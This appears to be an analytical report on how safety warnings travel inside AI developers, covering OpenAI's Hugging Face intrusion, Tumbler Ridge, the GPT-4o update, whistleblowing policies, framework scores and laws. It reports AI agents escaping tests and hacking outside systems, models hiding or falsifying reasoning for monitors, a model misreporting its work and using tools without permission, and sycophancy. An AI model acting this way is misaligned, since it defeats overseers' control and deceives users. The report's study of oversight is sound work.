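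In September, OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had detected. It paused training of its most advanced models. On September 28 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

Detection had therefore failed again, but this time leaders acted on their researchers' warning, which must have required a considerable sacrifice. Their decision is the best evidence that OpenAI's executives do not always put the schedule first. But they were under far more scrutiny than in the spring, so it does not show how they would treat a similar warning when scrutiny was lower.

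### What other developers knew

Other AI developers had the same problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing. 凤凰网 also names Google, and says that the models had attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge.

No AI developer commands another, so any failure to share such incidents between them is horizontal. If Anthropic or Meta knew of one before June 27, telling OpenAI would have given the on-call staff a precedent, and they might have seen the agents' movement around the network as the early stage of an escape. A report in May would have been even more useful, because OpenAI might then have isolated its tests more tightly before the hacking trials began.

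But the other companies could have shared a warning earlier only if they already knew about their own incidents. Axios and 凤凰网 do not report when the companies discovered them. If they found the incidents by searching old records after July 21, OpenAI's disclosure had alerted them and they had no earlier warning to give.

OpenAI may also have had information to share with Hugging Face. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run used other people's leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but the July agents also began with leaked credentials. If OpenAI had told Hugging Face's security staff in May, they could have looked for exposed credentials and cancelled them. OpenAI has not said whether any of its staff knew about the May activity at the time. The internal team that noticed unauthorised internet access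 that month might have discovered the account access by investigating further, in which case the failure to warn Hugging Face began as a failure inside OpenAI.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) describes growing calls from other companies for more information three days after the incident was disclosed. OpenAI gave a presentation at a security conference on August 5 and published its full report on August 26. Five weeks is not long for a complicated investigation, but other developers were presumably running similar tests during that time. With a short early notice that agents had cooperated and escaped, they would have known what to look for, and OpenAI could have published the technical details later.

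### What is still unknown

The biggest gaps concern particular people and decisions. OpenAI has not identified the team that noticed the problem in May or said whom that team told. It is unclear whom the on-call staff were advising on June 27, and whether the researchers running the test learned about the message board from them. If they did, the information crossed between teams and came with a reassurance. OpenAI has also not said who approved the restart on July 7, or what that person knew. The only public date for the two employees' emails is "months before" the intrusion.

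In a September 9 letter to Altman, US Senator Richard Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had told its board's Safety and Security Committee about the breaches, and whether the company had ever rejected the committee's recommendations (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). OpenAI says the committee provides independent oversight. If its members heard about the agents only in July, they could not have overseen the company's response to the earlier signs.

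The letter also suggests that more people at OpenAI may have known in June. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website, and suggested that OpenAI knew of the activity by June and cut off access. If they are right, somebody at the company knew that agents were communicating outside its network and treated this, too, as a security gap to close. Blumenthal also quotes an OpenAI staff member who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark is consistent with OpenAI having grown used to such behaviour, as NASA's managers had to damaged O-rings, but it comes from one unnamed person who gave no dates.

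OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its own processes affected its response. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, which would have to cover what staff knew as well as what the agents did. Some of the people best placed to help no longer work at OpenAI. The company fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact. The three then wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Legal inquiries may reveal some of what staff knew. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

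## Staff warnings that reached AI company leaders

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about unmonitored tests got a reply, so their warning reached the executives. Leaders who hear a warning may still not act because they lack a fact that would have made it convincing, because they have the facts but doubt that the danger is real, or because they accept the danger but decide that something else matters more. Better reporting fixes only the first problem. Leaders who doubt the danger need stronger evidence or more trust in their staff. If they have other priorities, only someone with power over them is likely to change the outcome.

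Outsiders often find it hard to tell which reason applied, because most of what the public knows comes from former staff, plaintiffs' lawyers and company spokespeople, all of whom have a stake in the answer.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account, and some recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. The attacker then opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting. This much is fairly well established. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

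Two accounts based on the same Wall Street Journal report disagree about who made the decision. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), the employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and took their recommendation to the company's leaders, who overruled them. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports instead that the dozen employees debated whether to alert police and decided against it. In the first account, leaders received a warning and rejected it, which is non-response. In the second, the warning may never have left the group discussing it.

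*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints over the shooting, filed in San Francisco on September 2 by people who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the police, but that the global affairs team overruled them. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads that team, which handles public relations and politics. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

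Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that political or public relations factors played any part. In his quoted remarks, he did not say who made the decision. Even if Kwon is right about Lehane, someone else in authority could have overruled the staff.

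OpenAI's stated policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The employees who wanted to report the account used almost the same words to describe the risk, so they seem to have agreed with the policy but disagreed about whether this user met its standard. A company spokesperson later said OpenAI had applied a "higher threshold". In late February 2026, its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had lowered the threshold. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI considers a referral. O'Leary added that OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to the police under the new policy.

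The old standard was close to the one Condoleezza Rice applied to the August 6 brief, that a warning must be specific to count. It also suggests that whoever made the decision had the information and doubted it. Between June 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI changed how much detail it required, while the flagged conversations stayed the same. But any threshold also involves a judgement about priorities. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and a low threshold would send the police after many people who were writing fiction or venting. Kwon also mentioned users' privacy, which is a legitimate consideration. The conversations are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the doubt was reasonable. It is also not known whether the police could have prevented the attack.

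This warning was about a user, not a model, so it is limited evidence of how leaders treat concerns about their own technology. Calling the police would not have delayed a product or helped a competitor, and it would have been a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a release. That makes the decision harder to excuse, but it also makes commercial pressure a less likely explanation. The failure to tell the Canadian police was horizontal, because OpenAI does not command them. If leaders did overrule their staff, that failure followed from a vertical one inside the company, much as the CIA never saw the Phoenix memo because FBI headquarters did not act on it.

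### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that went ahead despite testers' doubts. On April 25, 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who try out each model before launch said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of that feeling alone. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

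The people who made the decision knew about the testers' concern but doubted it. They had some reason to, since the testers had not said the model was sycophantic, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy for a while, but the company's pre-release tests did not include one for it. Such a test could have turned a vague unease into a measurement that the decision-makers could weigh against the other results.

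The evidence on the other side was also weaker than it looked. People often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor test of whether it flatters them. OpenAI thought one cause of the problem was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial therefore favoured the same fault that the training had probably introduced. President Bush was similarly reassured by 70 FBI investigations without knowing what had been counted.

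OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch, without naming anyone, so the doubts may have reached only the managers responsible for the update. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the measurements looked good.

### What OpenAI's board said it was not told

A warning may need to reach the board as well as the chief executive, because the board can dismiss him. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

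Helen Toner, one of those directors, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, describes another example in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Before GPT-4's release, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested a version of it in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. OpenAI's independent directors heard about the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it.

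If these accounts are right, information was lost at the last step before the board. The directors could not doubt or weigh it because they did not have it. The India test is the better example, because somebody had skipped a safety check. ChatGPT's launch was important news, but few people at OpenAI expected much of it, and nobody seems to have regarded it as a danger the board had to hear about. The corridor conversation, though it happened by chance, also supports Downs's advice that leaders should have ways to hear from people below the middle ranks.

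OpenAI's new board disputed that safety was the issue. It hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that his conduct had not required his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The finding about trust is compatible with most of what Toner said, since directors who keep learning important things by chance have good reason to stop trusting the chief executive who should have told them.

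### People who left, and people who stayed

Some of the best-known complaints about AI developers come from people who had no trouble being heard by company leaders. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work (research on making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes his statement that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. The leaders would therefore have known his views before he resigned.

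David Robinson similarly left OpenAI in October 2026. In three and a half years there, he had helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and needed safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

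He mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes a passage in which he calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices.

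OpenAI adopted iterative deployment openly, so Robinson's disagreement with its leaders is mainly about priorities. But his argument also bears on which warnings they will believe. A company that learns from failures will tend to treat them as the best evidence of danger and wait until after release to find out whether predicted ones occur. Employees who foresee a problem will then struggle to convince its leaders until it happens. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done both, but this doesn't refute the criticism that it usually waits for something to go wrong first.

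Some resignations are less informative. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, left in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", which could describe an ignored warning or a more personal unhappiness with the work.

The broadest account of what current staff think is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, 2026. It draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring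 them. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. Others, who knew directly what releasing the models would involve, feared executives would choose profits over safety.

The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) retold this as a split between ordinary researchers and executives. The split is less clear in the original report, because the researchers disagree with each other and the executives have publicly raised much the same concerns. Some researchers think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Altman endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development across the industry. When Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, he was quoting an essay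 by his chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The leaders of these companies therefore appear to have heard the general warning and not dismissed it, but they may lack the details. A chief executive can believe that AI is dangerous without having read the test results that frightened a particular researcher, just as senior officials in 2001 were alarmed about al Qaeda but did not know about Mihdhar. That would explain why staff find executives out of touch even though the executives sound worried. The fear about profits is a prediction about how leaders will choose when a valuable model is ready. It may well be right, but it doesn't show that they have already chosen badly. The two dozen sources show that the worry exists, but they are too few to show how common it is in companies with thousands of employees.

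### Warnings that leaders acted on

OpenAI's decision not to launch its model GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of leaders acting on an internal warning. OpenAI had planned the launch for October 2026 and announced its decision on September 28. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls this a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) and *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) treat it as a cancellation. Cancellation seems the better word, because OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

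According to Zeff, researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor because it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. Jain said it was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so holding it back meant giving up those improvements.

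In 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update when the measurements looked good, although testers felt that something was wrong. It cancelled the 2026 release after researchers found poor results on alignment tests. OpenAI's leaders may have become more cautious in between, but the researchers also had a much stronger case than the testers. Because the researchers had measurements to support their warning, the 2026 decision did not test OpenAI's promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence alone.

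Measurements had also slowed development of an earlier Astra model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, which it defines as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety tests, slowed development, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's own rules called for safeguards during development at that level, so staff did not have to persuade executives that the result mattered. Executives still had some discretion, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets them approve or reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*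 gives the Hugging Face intrusion as a second reason for urgency.

OpenAI's pauses in training are weaker evidence. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the September pause was the second in three months. The first followed the disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, and the second came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. Staff may have pressed for both pauses, but each time the leaders already knew of an incident and did not have to rely on anyone's warning to recognize the danger.

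An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, to allow more security work on a recent model. That is a costly step to take before a model exists. But the spokesperson did not attribute the delay to a staff warning, and it could equally have been the leaders' own idea.

### Why heeded warnings seldom become news

Zeff describes the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. The public certainly rarely hears of such cases. When leaders heed a warning, there is usually no accident to investigate or sue over, and the employee who raised the concern has no reason to resign or call a reporter. The company may also prefer not to announce that it built something unsafe, or to tell competitors what it was about to release. Many heeded warnings probably lead only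 to small changes, such as two more weeks of testing, which outsiders don't notice because they didn't know the launch date.

Selective publicity can make leaders seem to ignore warnings more often than they do. For example, suppose staff at a company give its leaders 100 serious warnings, and the leaders act on 80. If the public hears about 5 percent of the heeded warnings and 50 percent of the ignored ones, it will learn of four heeded warnings and ten ignored ones. The leaders will appear to have ignored about 71 percent of the warnings, though they ignored 20 percent.

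Companies sometimes have reason to publicise a warning they heeded. OpenAI announced its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show restraint. The timing suggests that the public is more likely to hear about caution when it helps a company's reputation, though it doesn't make the decision insincere.

Like official inquiries into disasters, the record also leaves out warnings that leaders ignored without harmful results. The known cases therefore make staff look more reliable, and leaders less responsive, than they probably are.

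Insiders' accounts are also more likely to reveal vertical failures than horizontal ones. An employee who warns an executive to no effect knows what happened, and may have the emails to prove it. When two teams each hold half of a warning and never share what they know, neither has a complaint to take to a newspaper. No CIA analyst could have complained in the summer of 2001 that someone had ignored a warning about Mukhtar, because nobody had yet put that warning together.

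## What AI companies' rules and staff surveys show

Insiders' accounts cover only the warnings somebody decided to talk about. A company's written rules apply to every warning, including those the public never hears about, but they show only what the company has promised to do, and it may not keep that promise.

### Scoring the safety frameworks

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will find and manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that doesn't mention a practice gets 0 percent, one that partly addresses it gets 25 percent, and one that describes it in substantial detail gets 75 percent. A firm promise earns more than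 a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher made the first pass through the criteria on governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

Most companies scored badly, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could feasibly have scored much higher. The table shows three criteria about communication with a company's leaders and one about sharing with outsiders.

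| Company | Reports risk to senior management and board | Has people who can challenge management | Speak-up culture | Shares information with peers and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 75% | 10% |
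| Amazon | 50% | 10% | 0% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Median | 25% | 10% | 5% | 25% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the most detailed rules for reporting upward. OpenAI's staff compile test results into a report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises the leadership. At Anthropic, similar reports go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework. The two share their decisions with the board. Amazon's framework requires staff to report any result above a danger threshold to the head of the team developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.

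These rules should get a bad test result to a company's leaders quite reliably, but they would help less with a warning that doesn't come from a planned test. OpenAI's responders learned about the agents' message board from a security alert, and the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had no measurement to put in a report.

No company scored above 50 percent for having people who can challenge management. OpenAI scored 50 percent for its Safety Advisory Group, but its framework lets leadership make decisions without the group. NVIDIA also scored 50 percent, for interviewing its engineers about possible threats. The interviews help managers hear about problems but don't give anyone the standing to oppose management.

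For the "speak-up culture" criterion, the researchers looked only for whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to let staff speak, so the name is misleading. Six companies scored zero. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent because both promise in their frameworks to provide an anonymous way to report noncompliance.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives a very different ranking. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, graded nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, using codes of conduct and survey answers as well as frameworks. xAI, which had scored 75 percent for its speak-up culture, averaged 1.0 out of 10. Google and Meta, which had scored zero, averaged 5.6 and 4.7. The rankings most likely differ because xAI mentions whistleblowers in its framework but has published little else about them, while Google and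 Meta keep their rules in other documents.

Reading every document still wouldn't show whether staff use a channel or whether anyone listens to them. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more than it publishes, or less. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. The scores also reflect whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. G42's high marks deserve some extra caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic's scores are for a May 2025 policy that it replaced in February 2026.

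### Who receives a report

OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January. Employees can go to their manager or to human resources, compliance or legal staff, or use a 24-hour Integrity Line that accepts anonymous reports. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and "certain issues may also be shared" with the board's audit committee. The announcement doesn't mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, which would be a more natural place to send a warning about a model.

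Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before the revision, objected that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against any complaint. That conflict of interest remains, though three other teams share the work. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that employees can report directly to a board member or committee, so an employee can bypass the executives. If an employee uses an ordinary channel, the company decides whether the board should know.

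Anthropic publishes its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. In February 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who have only a suspicion. The institute gave Anthropic full marks for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other, but none for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI got no marks on the first point and full marks on the second.

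Meta has a whistleblower policy that only its staff can read, and it is writing further rules for AI risks. Reports under the new rules will go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer is well placed to act on a warning, but may also be responsible for the problem. Google relies largely on its public code of conduct. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since OpenAI has published its policy, which is also mainly for its own staff. The institute found no public policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

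None of the nine companies earned any points for measuring whether its whistleblowing channel works, for example by tracking how long investigations take or how often people who use it suffer retaliation. Large companies in other industries, such as Volkswagen and Siemens, publish annual whistleblowing statistics. Without such statistics, outsiders can't tell whether staff leave a channel unused because they have no concerns or because they don't trust it.

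### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the law's rules for AI developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

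The quarterly rule is the most useful part for getting a warning past a reluctant manager, because executives can't lawfully keep a qualifying report from the board. But quarterly reporting can be too slow, since only two weeks passed between OpenAI's June 27 alert and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

The law is also narrow. Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents have the right to use the channel, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The testers' concerns about GPT-4o would have fallen far short of that threshold.

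SB 53 may already have had some effect. In late 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy set no deadlines for dealing with reports. By mid-2026 the company was promising to acknowledge a report within 7 days and to provide updates within 30, which is close to what the law requires.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also requires an anonymous channel and monthly updates. Starting in 2028, large developers will also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Although these reports go to the state, the requirement gives a company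 a reason to make sure that news of an incident travels quickly inside it.

The European Union's rules are softer on this point. Companies can sign its Code of Practice to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year.

The US Justice Department pays rewards for information about certain corporate crimes, but only if it doesn't already know about them. The law firm Debevoise warns in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that this encourages employees to go to the department before they tell their company. The concern is reasonable, but it may be overstated. The US financial regulator runs a similar programme, and three-quarters of the people who won its rewards had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing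 policies*, an appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI).

### What staff and whistleblowers report

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI employees with concerns, also interviewed current and former staff of leading AI developers. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One was poorly informed about the procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for reporting a concern, rather than dismissal.

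These answers are plausible because they resemble the reasons Milliken's interviewees gave for keeping quiet. But the appeal doesn't make clear how many people AIWI spoke to, and the interviews supported AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation are also probably less satisfied than their colleagues.

A larger survey by AIWI could give a better picture. AIWI has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions anonymously about barriers to speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. It developed the survey with Coventry University and plans to publish a report, but the survey's page doesn't include any results. The survey includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. AIWI promises not to collect metadata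 but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and this inconsistency might put off the most cautious employees. The survey will not compare companies, so it can't show whose rules work best.

Evidence from other industries suggests that whistleblowers often go outside their organisation when internal channels fail. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) picked 30 well-known whistleblowers at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower-support group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to somebody inside their organisation, but over 80 percent made their last report to an outsider, so at least 10 of the 15 who started inside later went outside.

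Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent damaged their careers (the ranges allow for missing information). Only 13 percent reported anonymously. In most cases the wrongdoing was continuing when they spoke up, and in cases with a known end date, it typically lasted about three years.

The move from internal to external reporting is consistent with leaders hearing a warning and not acting. But someone whose manager fixed the problem would not have become a famous whistleblower, so the sample can't show how often internal reports fail. Beri and Baker acknowledge that it contains only people who reported successfully, and that famous cases probably include too few anonymous ones. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American. Many involved fraud or other clear wrongdoing, whereas an AI researcher may warn about an uncertain danger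 that no rule forbids.

### Ways round a blocked chain

A board can also arrange to hear about problems without waiting for a whistleblower. Internal auditors, who are standard in banks and listed companies, check whether a company's controls work and report directly to its board, so a manager who has dismissed a warning can't stop them from mentioning it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests three things for them to examine at an AI developer: the models, the systems around them (such as monitoring and incident response), and the company's governance. Auditing governance includes checking how staff escalate problems and who can override a safety decision. Governance audits should be the cheapest of the three, and their findings should stay valid longest, because reporting lines change more slowly than models do.

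The EU code gives companies a reason to set up such a function. It requires them to assess whether their risk management works and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, though it doesn't require internal auditors. Seven of the twelve safety frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft's scored highest, at 50 percent.

An auditor at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have asked which tests were running without monitors, and could have told the board without an executive's permission. But auditors usually follow a plan the board approved months earlier, and a major new model appears about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues' figures. Auditors are therefore better at discovering that a channel is blocked than at delivering an urgent warning. They also need access to secrets that a company may not want to share widely, and they may struggle to stay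 independent at a company run by its founder.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. METR placed the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that in three weeks the evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. The second case was the six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed his company to a continuing arrangement, and Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators similar access at OpenAI.

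How companies handle evaluators' findings matters as much as the access evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each company make a senior employee formally accountable for its response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would publish a plan listing the recommendations it intended to adopt. If the company and its board failed to deal with a particularly serious problem, the evaluators could eventually take it to the government.

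This proposal does more to address non-response than any of the whistleblowing policies, because executives would have to ignore a warning in public. Its main weakness is that the company still sets the terms. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. Because the invitations are voluntary, a company can also stop making them, and it is most likely to do so when evaluators have found something serious.

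### Sharing between teams and between companies

The frameworks contain much less about sharing between teams. Anthropic's May 2025 policy promised to give staff summaries of test results, while OpenAI's framework lets employees request them. But employees can only request a summary if they know there is something to ask about. Israeli intelligence analysts had the same problem before October 7 with the pooled system they had to search. Amazon's rule is better in this respect, because a worrying result goes to the security chief as well as the head of model development. G42 has a management committee that includes its heads of responsible AI and technology risk and its top lawyer.

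Stelling and colleagues' governance criteria include having a central team that coordinates all of a company's work on AI risk. No company has such a team, though NVIDIA came closest with a score of 50 percent, and nine companies scored zero. None of the criteria directly covers whether teams tell each other what they find, and the laws on internal reporting don't require teams to do so. OpenAI's plan to specify which teams must take part in responding to an incident would help, but OpenAI made it only after an incident showed it was needed.

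Companies promise more about sharing information with each other. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to tell the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, about models with worrying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. Amazon promises in its framework to share attack patterns and countermeasures through the forum. Neither promise clearly covers agents that escape from a test, which was the news other developers needed before July 2026. Companies also worry that American antitrust law could treat cooperation between competitors as collusion. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued four developers, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. A factual notice that agents had broken out of a test should be much easier to defend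 than an agreement on the pace of development, but a cautious lawyer may still advise against sending such a notice until regulators say it is allowed.

Inside companies, the rules therefore cover the vertical direction better than the horizontal, since upward reporting has formal routes, named recipients and now legal deadlines. The gap is smaller if sharing with outsiders is included, because the median framework scored 25 percent both on that and on reporting to senior management and the board.

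### Whether leaders have to respond

These rules can ensure that leaders hear a warning, and a few require them to reply, but none requires them to follow the warning. A company could apparently meet its monthly duty under SB 53 by telling the employee that it had investigated and decided to take no action.

OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It is reasonable to ask that somebody be able to overrule the executives, more so than to ask that any worried employee be able to cancel a release, which a company could hardly allow. OpenAI's framework meets this demand on paper, because the board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports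 from the executives. At Google DeepMind, the Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

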